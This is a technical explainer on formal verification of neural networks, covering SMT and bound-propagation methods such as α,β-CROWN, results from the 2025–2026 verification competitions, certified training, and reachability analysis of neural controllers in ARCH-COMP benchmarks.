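Marabou can also check networks unrelated to images or aircraft, such as Decima, which schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Wu and colleagues describe using Marabou to check that users can't get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved this for the vast majority of the job profiles the researchers examined and found violations in some others.

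Marabou came second in the 2023 network-verification competition, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) does not list it among the 2025 tools. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, mainly computes bounds on a network's output and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Its developers, Li and colleagues, argue that SMT and mixed-integer methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. But α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks, and the runner-up, NeuralSAT, builds on the architecture of SMT solvers.

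Rankings can also hide how much the tools differ on individual problems. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran five complete verifiers, including Marabou, on 2,500 robustness questions about digit classifiers. Of these, 1,913 were solved by at least one verifier, but only 42 by all five. Someone with one hard question may gain more from trying another solver than from running the first one longer.

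### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The main idea is to turn a logic formula into a network, so that a method that verifies every network quickly would also solve every formula quickly.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then $1 - p$ computes "not $p$", and $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - p - q)$ computes "$p$ or $q$". Adding the results counts how many clauses are true. The earlier formula about two pumps, $(p \lor q) \land \lnot p \land \lnot q$, becomes

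$$S(p, q) = \big[1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - p - q)\big] + (1 - p) + (1 - q)$$

The formula has a solution only if $S$ can reach 3 when each input is 0 or 1. None of the four input combinations makes $S$ greater than 2, so the formula has no solution.

A network also accepts fractions, and these can produce false solutions. The clauses $p \lor q$, $p \lor \lnot q$, $\lnot p \lor q$ and $\lnot p \lor \lnot q$ can't all be true, but with $p = q = 0.5$ the network computes 1 for each of them. The proof therefore needs additional neurons that force every input to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the neurons in the original proof let every value between 0 and 1 through. They replaced them with the condition

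$$\text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - p) + \text{ReLU}(p - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12 = 0$$

which holds only for $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

NP-completeness also requires that a correct "yes" answer has a short proof. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input as this proof, but they had not shown that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which neurons are on or off. Once that list is fixed, the whole network is linear, so the remaining problem can be solved in polynomial time.

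The problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It is also hard if the weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. However, these results concern the worst case, and networks are not trained to encode difficult logic problems.

The number of unstable neurons matters more than the number of weights. With $k$ unstable neurons, a solver has to solve at most $2^k$ linear problems. Extra weights make each problem larger, but one extra unstable neuron can double the number of problems. Ten unstable neurons give at most 1,024 problems, even in a network with millions of weights.

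The input region determines which neurons are unstable, so its size can greatly affect how long a proof takes. If we restrict $N$ to inputs from 0.2 to 1, both of its neurons are always on and $N(x) = 1 - x$, so no cases remain. In Katz and colleagues' robustness tests, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that, for one point on one aircraft network, changes of up to 0.01 in each input left the advice the same. For changes of up to 0.1 at the same point, it took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours. Property 7, which timed out, covered almost the entire input space of its network.

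### Networks with very coarse numbers

The encodings above treat a network's values as real numbers, but networks on chips with little memory often use less precise ones. In a binarized network, the weights and the neurons' outputs are all $+1$ or $-1$. Each neuron's output then depends only on how many of its inputs agree in sign with their weights, and a SAT solver can handle that directly.

Take a neuron with inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, weights $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, and no added constant. If "true" stands for $+1$, its output $o$ is true exactly when at least two of $a$, $\lnot b$ and $c$ are true. Six clauses express this:

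$$(\lnot o \lor a \lor \lnot b)\ \land\ (\lnot o \lor a \lor c)\ \land\ (\lnot o \lor \lnot b \lor c)$$
$$(o \lor \lnot a \lor b)\ \land\ (o \lor \lnot a \lor \lnot c)\ \land\ (o \lor b \lor \lnot c)$$

The first line rules out a true output with fewer than two agreements, and the second rules out a false output with two or more.

Listing the combinations like this soon becomes impossible. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about $10^{29}$ clauses for the first direction alone. The usual remedy is to add variables that keep a running count. Let $s_{i,j}$ mean that at least $j$ of the first $i$ inputs agree with their weights, and let $m_i$ mean that input $i$ agrees. Then

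$$s_{i,j} \leftrightarrow s_{i-1,j} \lor (m_i \land s_{i-1,j-1})$$

This encoding needs about 5,000 extra variables for the neuron and a few times as many clauses. It is exact, with no rounding. But nearly every neuron becomes a yes-or-no choice for the solver, and networks restricted to two values are often less accurate.

Quantized networks are a more common compromise. They typically store numbers as 8-bit integers, rounding results and clipping those outside the permitted range. A proof about the original network may not hold for the quantized copy. Suppose a chip rounds the output of $\text{ReLU}(x+1)$ to the nearest 0.25 and the output of $\text{ReLU}(x)$ to the nearest 0.5. At $x = 0.2$, the outputs 1.2 and 0.2 become 1.25 and 0, so the chip computes $N(0.2) = 1.25$ instead of 0.8, which exceeds the limit of 1 that we proved above.

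A bit-precise encoding avoids this gap by representing every stored number as bits and every operation as the logic circuit that performs it. An SMT solver for fixed-width integers then usually translates the circuit into a SAT problem, which can be very large. For example, suppose a neuron has 100 inputs and 8-bit weights, each with four bits set to 1. Multiplying by such a weight means adding four shifted copies of the input, so the neuron needs about 400 additions. If each is 23 bits wide, that makes 9,200 one-bit adders. An adder needs eight clauses for its sum and six for its carry, so this one neuron produces almost 130,000 clauses. The translation also obscures the linear equations that simplex exploits.

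Another option is to keep the equations and add rounding and clipping as separate constraints, as Wu and colleagues report for Marabou. This avoids the adders, but a rounded 8-bit output can have as many as 256 levels, whereas a ReLU has only two linear pieces. According to Wu and colleagues, users also had to write the rounding and clipping steps by hand, because common tools such as PyTorch could not save quantized networks in the standard file format. If users round ties up and the chip rounds them down, the proof applies to a slightly different network from the one on the chip.

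## Bounding a network's output without examining every case

The network $N(x) = \text{ReLU}(x+1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The proof in the preceding section needed two cases, but a large network can have far more cases than any solver could examine. Most leading verifiers therefore start with a faster calculation called bound propagation, which turns limits on a network's input into limits on its output. If those limits are tight enough, the verifier doesn't have to examine any cases.

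### From intervals to lines

The simplest form of bound propagation is interval arithmetic. In the example, $\text{ReLU}(x+1)$ lies between 0 and 2, and $\text{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. $N$ is therefore at most $2 - 0 = 2$ and at least $0 - 2 = -2$. Both bounds are correct, but the upper bound is too weak to prove $N(x) \le 1$.

In the earlier example of $f(x) - 2x$, interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if each had its own $x$. In a deep network, each layer can widen ranges that are already too wide. But the method is very fast, taking only about as much computation as running the network twice.

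Linear bound propagation is more precise because it keeps $x$ in the formula. The first neuron is always on, so $x + 1$ can replace it exactly. No single line matches the second neuron, but two lines can enclose it. For a neuron whose input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, the general bounds are

$$\alpha z \ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

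The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. Neurons that are always on or always off need no such lines and cause no error.

Since $N$ subtracts $2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, an upper bound on $N$ needs the lower line:

$$N(x) \ \le\ x + 1 - 2\alpha x \ =\ 1 + (1 - 2\alpha)\,x$$

A linear function on an interval reaches its maximum at an endpoint. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is $x + 1$, which reaches 2 at $x = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ it is $1 - x$, which reaches 2 at $x = -1$. But with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ the $x$ terms cancel and the bound is exactly 1, which proves the property without splitting into cases. The upper line also gives an exact lower bound, because $N(x) \ge x + 1 - 2 \cdot \tfrac{x+1}{2} = 0$.

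In a larger network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each unstable neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. Li and colleagues write the result as

$$F(x) \ \ge\ a^{\top} x + b$$

To find the smallest value of the right-hand side, the verifier sets each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper limit. This takes little time even with thousands of inputs. The same method works for sines, products and other functions that two linear functions can bound from above and below, so an engineer can include the equations of a physical system in the calculation.

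As with the mixed-integer encoding, loose values of $l$ and $u$ make the result less accurate. The largest gap between a ReLU and its upper line is $-ul/(u-l)$, which is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1 but 5 for a range from −10 to 10.

Some verifiers, including PyRAT and CORA, use zonotopes, which are shapes that record how several quantities depend on the same sources of uncertainty. The standard zonotope encloses a ReLU between two parallel lines with slope $u/(u-l)$. For $N$ this slope is $\tfrac12$, so the method proves the property immediately. If $x$ could go up to 3, the slope would be $\tfrac34$ and the bound would rise to 1.5, even though $N$ would still never exceed 1.

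### How the CROWN methods recover precision

CROWN, published in 2018, sets each lower slope by a fixed rule, typically to 1 if most of the neuron's input range is positive and to 0 if most of it is negative. Either choice gives a bound of 2 for $N$, so CROWN alone cannot prove the property.

α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to improve the bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights. If it starts with $\alpha = 0$, the bound on $N$ falls from 2 to 1 as $\alpha$ rises to $\tfrac12$. Because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, the calculation can stop at any time without producing a false proof. According to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues, the method optimises the bounds on the inner layers and on the output together.

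β-CROWN makes better use of case splits. Suppose the verifier considers the case in which the second neuron of $N$ is on, so $N(x) = 1 - x$. If the calculation still lets $x$ range from −1 to 1, it gives a bound of 2 at $x = -1$, where the neuron would actually be off. But in this case $x \ge 0$, so adding $\beta x$ with any $\beta \ge 0$ keeps the bound valid:

$$N(x) \ \le\ 1 - x + \beta x$$

With $\beta = 1$, the bound is 1. In a network this small, the verifier could have restricted $x$ to the range from 0 to 1 instead. But for a neuron deep inside a network, the condition that the neuron is on rarely corresponds to a simple range for each input. β-CROWN can still use that condition without solving a separate linear program.

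Even with the best slopes, some error remains because the method encloses each neuron separately. Take $a = \text{ReLU}(x+y)$ and $b = \text{ReLU}(x-y)$, with $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1. Their sum never exceeds 2, but the two upper lines add up to $x + 2$, which reaches 3. Adjusting $\alpha$ can't help, because it affects only the lower lines. The inequality

$$a + b \ \le\ x + 1$$

holds for every permitted input and reduces the bound to 2. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, because it cuts away impossible combinations of values and keeps all the real ones. GCP-CROWN (2022) added cutting planes to bound propagation. BICCOS (2024) derives them from cases that the verifier has already settled. If no violation exists with neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, for example, BICCOS can rule out that combination in the rest of the search.

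### Branch and bound

When the first bound is too weak, a verifier divides the problem and tries again. A typical branch-and-bound search works as follows:

1. The verifier looks for a counterexample with a quick search, often projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly moves an input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and returns it to the permitted region whenever it leaves.
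2. If the search finds nothing, the verifier bounds the output over the whole region. It stops if the bound proves the property.
3. Otherwise, it splits the region in two, either by halving the range of one input or by treating the "on" and "off" cases of an unstable neuron separately.
4. It bounds the output in each part, discards the parts where the bound proves the property, and keeps the others on a list.
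5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty, a counterexample turns up, or time runs out.

With $\alpha = 0$, the first bound on $N$ is 2. Splitting at $x = 0$ gives $N(x) = x + 1$ on the left and $N(x) = 1 - x$ on the right. Neither exceeds 1 on its side, so the list is empty and the proof is complete.

Splitting on inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of the five inputs to an aircraft network gives 32 regions, but doing the same for an image with 3,072 numbers would give $2^{3072}$. PyRAT therefore splits inputs for smaller networks and neurons for larger ones, as its developers explain in Ladner and colleagues. Once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron in a ReLU network as active or inactive, the remaining problem is linear, so the search must eventually end. Splitting never makes a function such as the sine exactly linear, but it does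 reduce the error.

This method suits graphics processors because computing a bound is mostly matrix multiplication, and every region on the list uses the same network weights. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once. Linear programming can give tighter bounds for each region, but each pivot in the simplex method depends on the one before. Computing rough bounds for many small regions is often faster than computing precise bounds for a few large ones.

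A newer technique, Clip-and-Verify, removes the part of a region that a bound has already proved safe. With $\alpha = 0$, the bound $N(x) \le x + 1$ proves the property for every $x \le 0$. Only the range from 0 to 1 remains, where $N(x) = 1 - x$, so the next bound finishes the proof. In Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team says the technique cut problem size and running time by more than half when they verified functions used to prove that a controller is stable.

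### What verifiers could solve in 2026

α,β-CROWN, which combines these methods, won the 2026 network-verification competition in Lisbon. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. It also solved all 245 problems in the extended track.

Vibecheck came second in the main track, with 3,108 problems solved. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck received no penalties, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that its code is correct. PyRAT finished third and NeuralSAT fourth.

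The 13 tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, often less than two minutes. Tools earned no extra points for finishing early. On each of the 24 main benchmarks, the best tool received 100 points and the others received a proportionate share, so a set of 12 problems counted as much as a set of 1,080. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 points and Vibecheck 2,279. Both teams had helped to design the test. At least seven of the main benchmarks came from the α,β-CROWN team and at least three from Bak's group.

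The 2025 competition was smaller. Kaulen and colleagues list 16 regular benchmarks, nine extended benchmarks and eight teams, one of which withdrew. PyRAT again came third, behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

Verifiers now perform much better on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks than they did in 2017. That year, Reluplex needed days for some properties and left others undecided. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems in this benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Faster hardware accounts for part of the difference.

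The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the benchmarks in Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
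| Power-grid control | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Here too, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGG-16, but only 62 per cent of those on vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 properties allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves few neurons unstable. The transformers contain softmax and other functions that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU.

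Binarized networks cause a different problem because their neurons' outputs jump from −1 to +1. When a neuron's input can have either sign, no pair of lines bounds its output closely. None of the tools proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, although three found counterexamples.

In the sentence benchmark, a separate model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier checks only a small classifier that takes 30 of those numbers as input, not a large language model. The properties cover boxes around the numbers for a set of reworded sentences, so a proof doesn't apply to a rewording that falls outside its box.

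Some benchmark designers also simplified their networks so that the tools could handle them. For instance, they gave the vision transformers fewer layers and replaced a standard operation, and the resulting classifiers were only about 60 per cent accurate. In another benchmark, the designers replaced a tree of small networks with one larger network because the tools could not easily handle the switch between them. Someone verifying a network already in use can't make such changes, so these results may overstate what the tools can do with such a network.

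SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, shows how much bounds can prove without branching. It searched for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, then tried CROWN and α-CROWN. It found 1,007 violations to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may account for part of the gap. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100, largely because the benchmark's designers had removed the problems that plain CROWN could solve.

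### Where the tools disagreed

The most striking disagreement was over the vision transformers, where a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties and α,β-CROWN proved only 123. Ladner and colleagues note that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its designers had filtered out most of the properties with easily found counterexamples. A false claim of proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its result needs an independent check.

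Other benchmarks test for such errors directly. One contains networks with hidden counterexamples that projected gradient descent has difficulty finding. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 problems but received a penalty on the last one. Vibecheck solved only 53 but scored higher because it received no penalty. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark and another 86 on the sentence benchmark. If those 86 answers had earned zero points instead of penalties, NeuralSAT would have narrowly beaten PyRAT for third place.

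A tool can be penalized without having claimed a false proof. One newcomer, Agate, received 955 of the 1,135 penalties, and its developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The competition also gives credit for some answers that aren't proofs. SobolBox tests a carefully chosen sample of inputs and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay within the limit. The competition counted 204 of these answers as verified, although SobolBox's developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

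Two tools can disagree about a property without either losing points. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 properties proved and 16 violated, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations, so at least one property was reported as both proved and violated. A rule for borderline cases probably explains this. If a counterexample misses a violation by no more than 0.0001 when the organisers run the network, it earns full points but doesn't count as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof.

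### Training a network to be easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. Between −1 and 1, the following network gives exactly the same outputs as $N$:

$$M(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Neither ReLU can be negative, so interval arithmetic gives $M(x) \le 1$, whereas for $N$ it gave an upper bound of only 2. Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify. A tool called ReluSplitter increases the number of unstable neurons without changing the function the network computes, and researchers use it to create harder test problems.

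Certified training favours weights that make a network easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on the training examples. Certified training also computes bounds on the output for a small region around each example, and reduces the worst error that those bounds allow. It can do this by making the network more robust or by making the bounds tighter. Many of these methods use interval arithmetic because it is quick to compute and training repeats the calculation many times.

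The benefit is a higher certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained in this way. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one network classified 83.5 per cent of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66 per cent for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale in each pixel value. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 reached 57.2 per cent accuracy, with 35.5 per cent certified. Ordinary training can exceed 90 per cent accuracy on this collection, so training for robustness reduces accuracy considerably.

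Verification is difficult even for these networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, which adds up to about 35 days of computing. Timeouts also make it harder to compare networks. A wider version of the first CIFAR-10 network was more accurate but had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3 per cent compared with 66 per cent, and more timeouts, 14.3 per cent compared with 6.6 per cent. If the property held in every case that timed out, the wider network would score higher, at 74.6 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent.

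For the competition, the organisers chose 60 problems of varying difficulty from these six networks, including 18 that had timed out in the earlier trial. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33.

Certified training changes a network's weights, so it is not an option for someone who has to verify a finished network. The developer can retrain, but the new network may behave differently, and earlier tests or approvals may not apply to it. An outside verifier may also lack the training data or permission to change anything. Rewriting $N$ as $M$ would preserve the outputs, but for a much larger network, someone would have to find a version that is easier to verify and prove the two equivalent. Otherwise, the verifier can allow more time, try another tool, or settle for a weaker property or a smaller input region.

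## Computing where a neural-controlled system can go in a limited time

A proof about a controller network usually covers a single call, but a physical system calls its controller again and again. Let $x$ be a cart's position in metres, measured from a target at 0, and let a small network set the cart's speed:

$$u = -\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

This equals $-x$ for every $x$, so a verifier can prove that the network always steers the cart towards the target. Suppose the controller reads the position every half second and holds the speed constant in between. The next position is

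$$x' = x + 0.5u$$

and the distance from the target halves every time. If the controller reads the position only every three seconds, the next position is $x + 3u = -2x$. The cart overshoots the target, and each overshoot is twice as large as the last. The network is the same in both loops, so no property of the network alone can tell the safe one from the unsafe one.

### One cycle of reachability analysis

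The reachable set contains all states that a system can enter from a given set of starting states. Reachability tools compute an over-approximation of it, one control cycle at a time:

1. The tool starts with a set of possible states.
2. It bounds the network's output over that set, often with the linear bounds described in the preceding section.
3. It computes where the physics can carry those states under those outputs before the controller's next reading.
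4. It checks the resulting set against the property and uses it as the starting set for the next cycle.

If the set computed for each control cycle contains all possible behaviour in that cycle, the sets together contain every possible run. The system is safe for the time covered if none of the sets touches the unsafe region. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the tool can show that at some moment the whole set lies inside the goal region.

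An overlap with the unsafe region may be a false alarm, so tools also simulate individual runs to look for a counterexample. Simulations have numerical errors, so some tools then repeat an apparently unsafe run with reachability analysis to confirm it.

In step 3, the tool also has to cover the time between readings. A car could be in front of a post at one reading and behind it at the next, having hit it in between. Most tools therefore compute a set that encloses the motion during each short interval. Researchers call a chain of such sets a flowpipe.

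### How the error builds up

Suppose the cart starts within one metre of the target, so $|x| \le 1$. Its true range after three cycles is 0.125 metres on either side of the target.

A tool that treats $x$ and $u$ as independent intervals gets a very different answer. If $r$ is the current limit on $|x|$, then $u$ also lies between $-r$ and $r$, so the tool computes an upper bound of $1.5r$ for $x + 0.5u$. Reaching that bound would require the network to steer the cart away from the target, which never happens.

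Linear bounds preserve part of the dependence of $u$ on $x$. With a slope of ½ in the lower bound of each ReLU, they give

$$-x - \tfrac{r}{2} \ \le\ u\ \le\ -x + \tfrac{r}{2}$$

Substituting this into the loop puts $x'$ within $0.25r$ of $0.5x$, so $|x'|$ is at most $0.75r$.

| Cycle | True limit on $\lvert x\rvert$ | Independent intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
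| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.375 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.056 |

Each cycle starts from the previous cycle's over-approximation, so errors compound. If the cart must stay within two metres of the target, the interval method fails to prove this in the second cycle, while the linear bounds prove it for any number of cycles. The linear bounds are still loose, and after three cycles their limit is more than three times the true one.

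Splitting the starting set at 0 removes the remaining error in the linear bounds. On each side, one ReLU is always off and the other always on, so the bounds are exact and the range halves as it should. Splitting helps the interval method much less. For positions from 0 to 1, the speed lies between −1 and 0, and the method still gives a range of −0.5 to 1 for the next position.

With more than one state variable, the shape of the set matters too. For example, suppose a system rotates a square of possible states by 45 degrees in each cycle. A tool that stores only upright boxes must enclose the tilted square in a new box each cycle, which makes the sides about 1.41 times as long. After eight cycles the true square is back where it started, but the box has sides 16 times as long. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect.

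### Shapes that limit the error

Zonotopes avoid this particular problem. A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$, and it contains every point

$$c + a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 + \dots + a_m g_m, \qquad -1 \le a_i \le 1$$

The tool rotates the set by rotating its centre and vectors, which adds no error. Nonlinear physics causes errors, which the tool covers by adding vectors. The number of vectors grows with every cycle, so the tool eventually has to merge some, which makes the set larger.

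A zonotope has straight edges, but the true reachable set may be curved. For example, a car that drives ten metres with an uncertain heading ends up somewhere on an arc. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the coefficients $a_i$, so they can curve along the arc instead of enclosing it in a wide polygon.

Taylor models combine a polynomial with an interval for the remaining error. For $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5, for example,

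$$\sin x \in x + [-0.021,\ 0.021]$$

If the physics contains the term $x - \sin x$, the two copies of $x$ cancel and only the small interval remains. Bounding $x$ and $\sin x$ with independent intervals would give a range of almost ±1.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how a tool builds such a model for a short stretch of motion. The tool computes a polynomial that approximates the solution of the equations of motion and guesses an interval for the error. It then puts the polynomial and the guessed error through the equations. If the resulting error fits inside the guess, the guess was large enough and the tool can try to tighten it. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the guess and repeats the check.

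The tool must also preserve the dependence of $u$ on $x$ when it passes the network's bounds to the physics calculation. Reducing the linear bounds to plain intervals discards this dependence, so Shen and Chou insert the linear bounds directly into the Taylor model. Error can still accumulate over long periods.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured how large this error becomes. They computed the states from which a rover with a neural controller might hit an obstacle, using both the set-based tool NNV and their own method. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. NNV put an upright box around the set after each step, so wrapping probably explains much of the difference.

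Their own method solves an equation on a grid of states, working backwards from the obstacle, so it doesn't have to fit the set into a particular shape. But the grid had 100 points for each of the rover's three state variables, or a million in total. At the same resolution, a drone with 12 state variables would need $10^{24}$ points. The grid also introduces numerical error, so the comparison shows how loose NNV was but doesn't give the exact answer.

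### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems. It runs the tools on the same hardware but doesn't rank them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for systems with neural controllers. The competition tested four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and CROWN-Reach combines linear network bounds with Taylor models of the physics. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physics, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes (shapes with flat faces).

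The cruise-control benchmark has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of two cars. The car in front starts at a position between 90 and 110 metres and travels at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The car behind starts between 10 and 11 metres and travels at 30 to 30.2. The car in front then brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the car behind, with a new reading every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, the gap must satisfy

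$$x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} \ \ge\ 10 + 1.4\, v_{\text{ego}}$$

where "ego" is the car behind. All four tools proved this, in times ranging from 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The proof covers 50 control cycles and no more. When it ends, the car in front is still moving at about 23 metres per second and still braking, so the proof doesn't show what happens if it brakes to a stop. Guarantees without a time limit need other methods, which the next section describes.

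| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.1 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight, staying within limits | 4 | Proved, 9 s | Proved, 3 s | – | Proved, 66 s |
| The same cart reaching a target, two controllers | 4 | Proved, 2 and 5 s | Proved, 6 and 7 s | Proved, under 0.1 s | Proved, 0.1 s |
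| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 11 s | – | Proved, 7 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Violated | Proved, 4 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | – | Proved, 14 min |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | Violated | Violated | – | Violated |
| Airplane | 12 | Violated | Violated | – | Violated |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | Proved, 5 s | Proved, 3 s | Unclear | Proved, 7 s |
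| Quadrotor | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | – | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | Proved, 7 min | Proved, 2 min | – | Unknown |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Pole balancing on a cart | 4 | Proved for a smaller starting set | Unknown | – | – |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 3 proved, 5 violated | 3 proved, 5 violated | – | 2 proved, 2 violated |

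A dash means that the competition report gives no result.

No tool solved the docking benchmark, although its physics is linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the property being checked, a speed limit that rises nonlinearly with the distance between the two spacecraft. The starting set also leaves almost no room for error, since the speed in its worst corner is 0.396 metres per second and the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting speeds.

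Pole balancing is difficult to verify because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property covers ten seconds, or 500 control cycles. CORA proved the property only after each side of the starting set was shrunk to 40 per cent of its original length, leaving less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

Other proofs depended on splitting the starting set. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided it into 1,024 parts, while JuliaReach completed a proof only after shrinking the range of each uncertain variable by a factor of 100. In the navigation benchmark, where a robot has to avoid an obstacle, CORA needed almost seven minutes to verify the ordinary controller but about two seconds for one trained on sets of uncertain states. In the double pendulum benchmark, the controller labeled "more robust" violated its property, but it had to meet tighter limits than the "less robust" one, so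 their results don't show which controller is better.

immrax answered a slightly different question from the other tools. It assumed that the controller reacts continuously, whereas in the benchmarks it holds each output until the next reading. This explains its result on the single pendulum, where a run under continuous control misses the safe range. The toy cart shows that the difference can also hide a danger, since continuous control would bring the cart smoothly to the target even where a three-second delay makes it diverge. On attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in one place and describe it as a proof in another.

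A year earlier, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, tested five tools, including NNV, on the same 12 benchmarks. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same problems as before, though JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons each, far fewer than the largest networks that tools can verify in isolation.

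### Collision avoidance as a loop

VerticalCAS is a closed-loop system related to the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex analyzed. Every second, it issues the pilot an advisory on how to change altitude, using one of nine networks selected by the previous advisory. Each network takes three inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's own aircraft, and the time until the two are no longer horizontally separated. The network scores nine possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to strong climbs and descents, and the system issues the one with the highest score.

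In the benchmark, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below and the pilot's aircraft is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds, whichever acceleration the pilot chooses from those the advisory permits. There are often three choices, so there can be as many as 59,049 sequences of choices over ten seconds. The tools instead analyzed simplified cases in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

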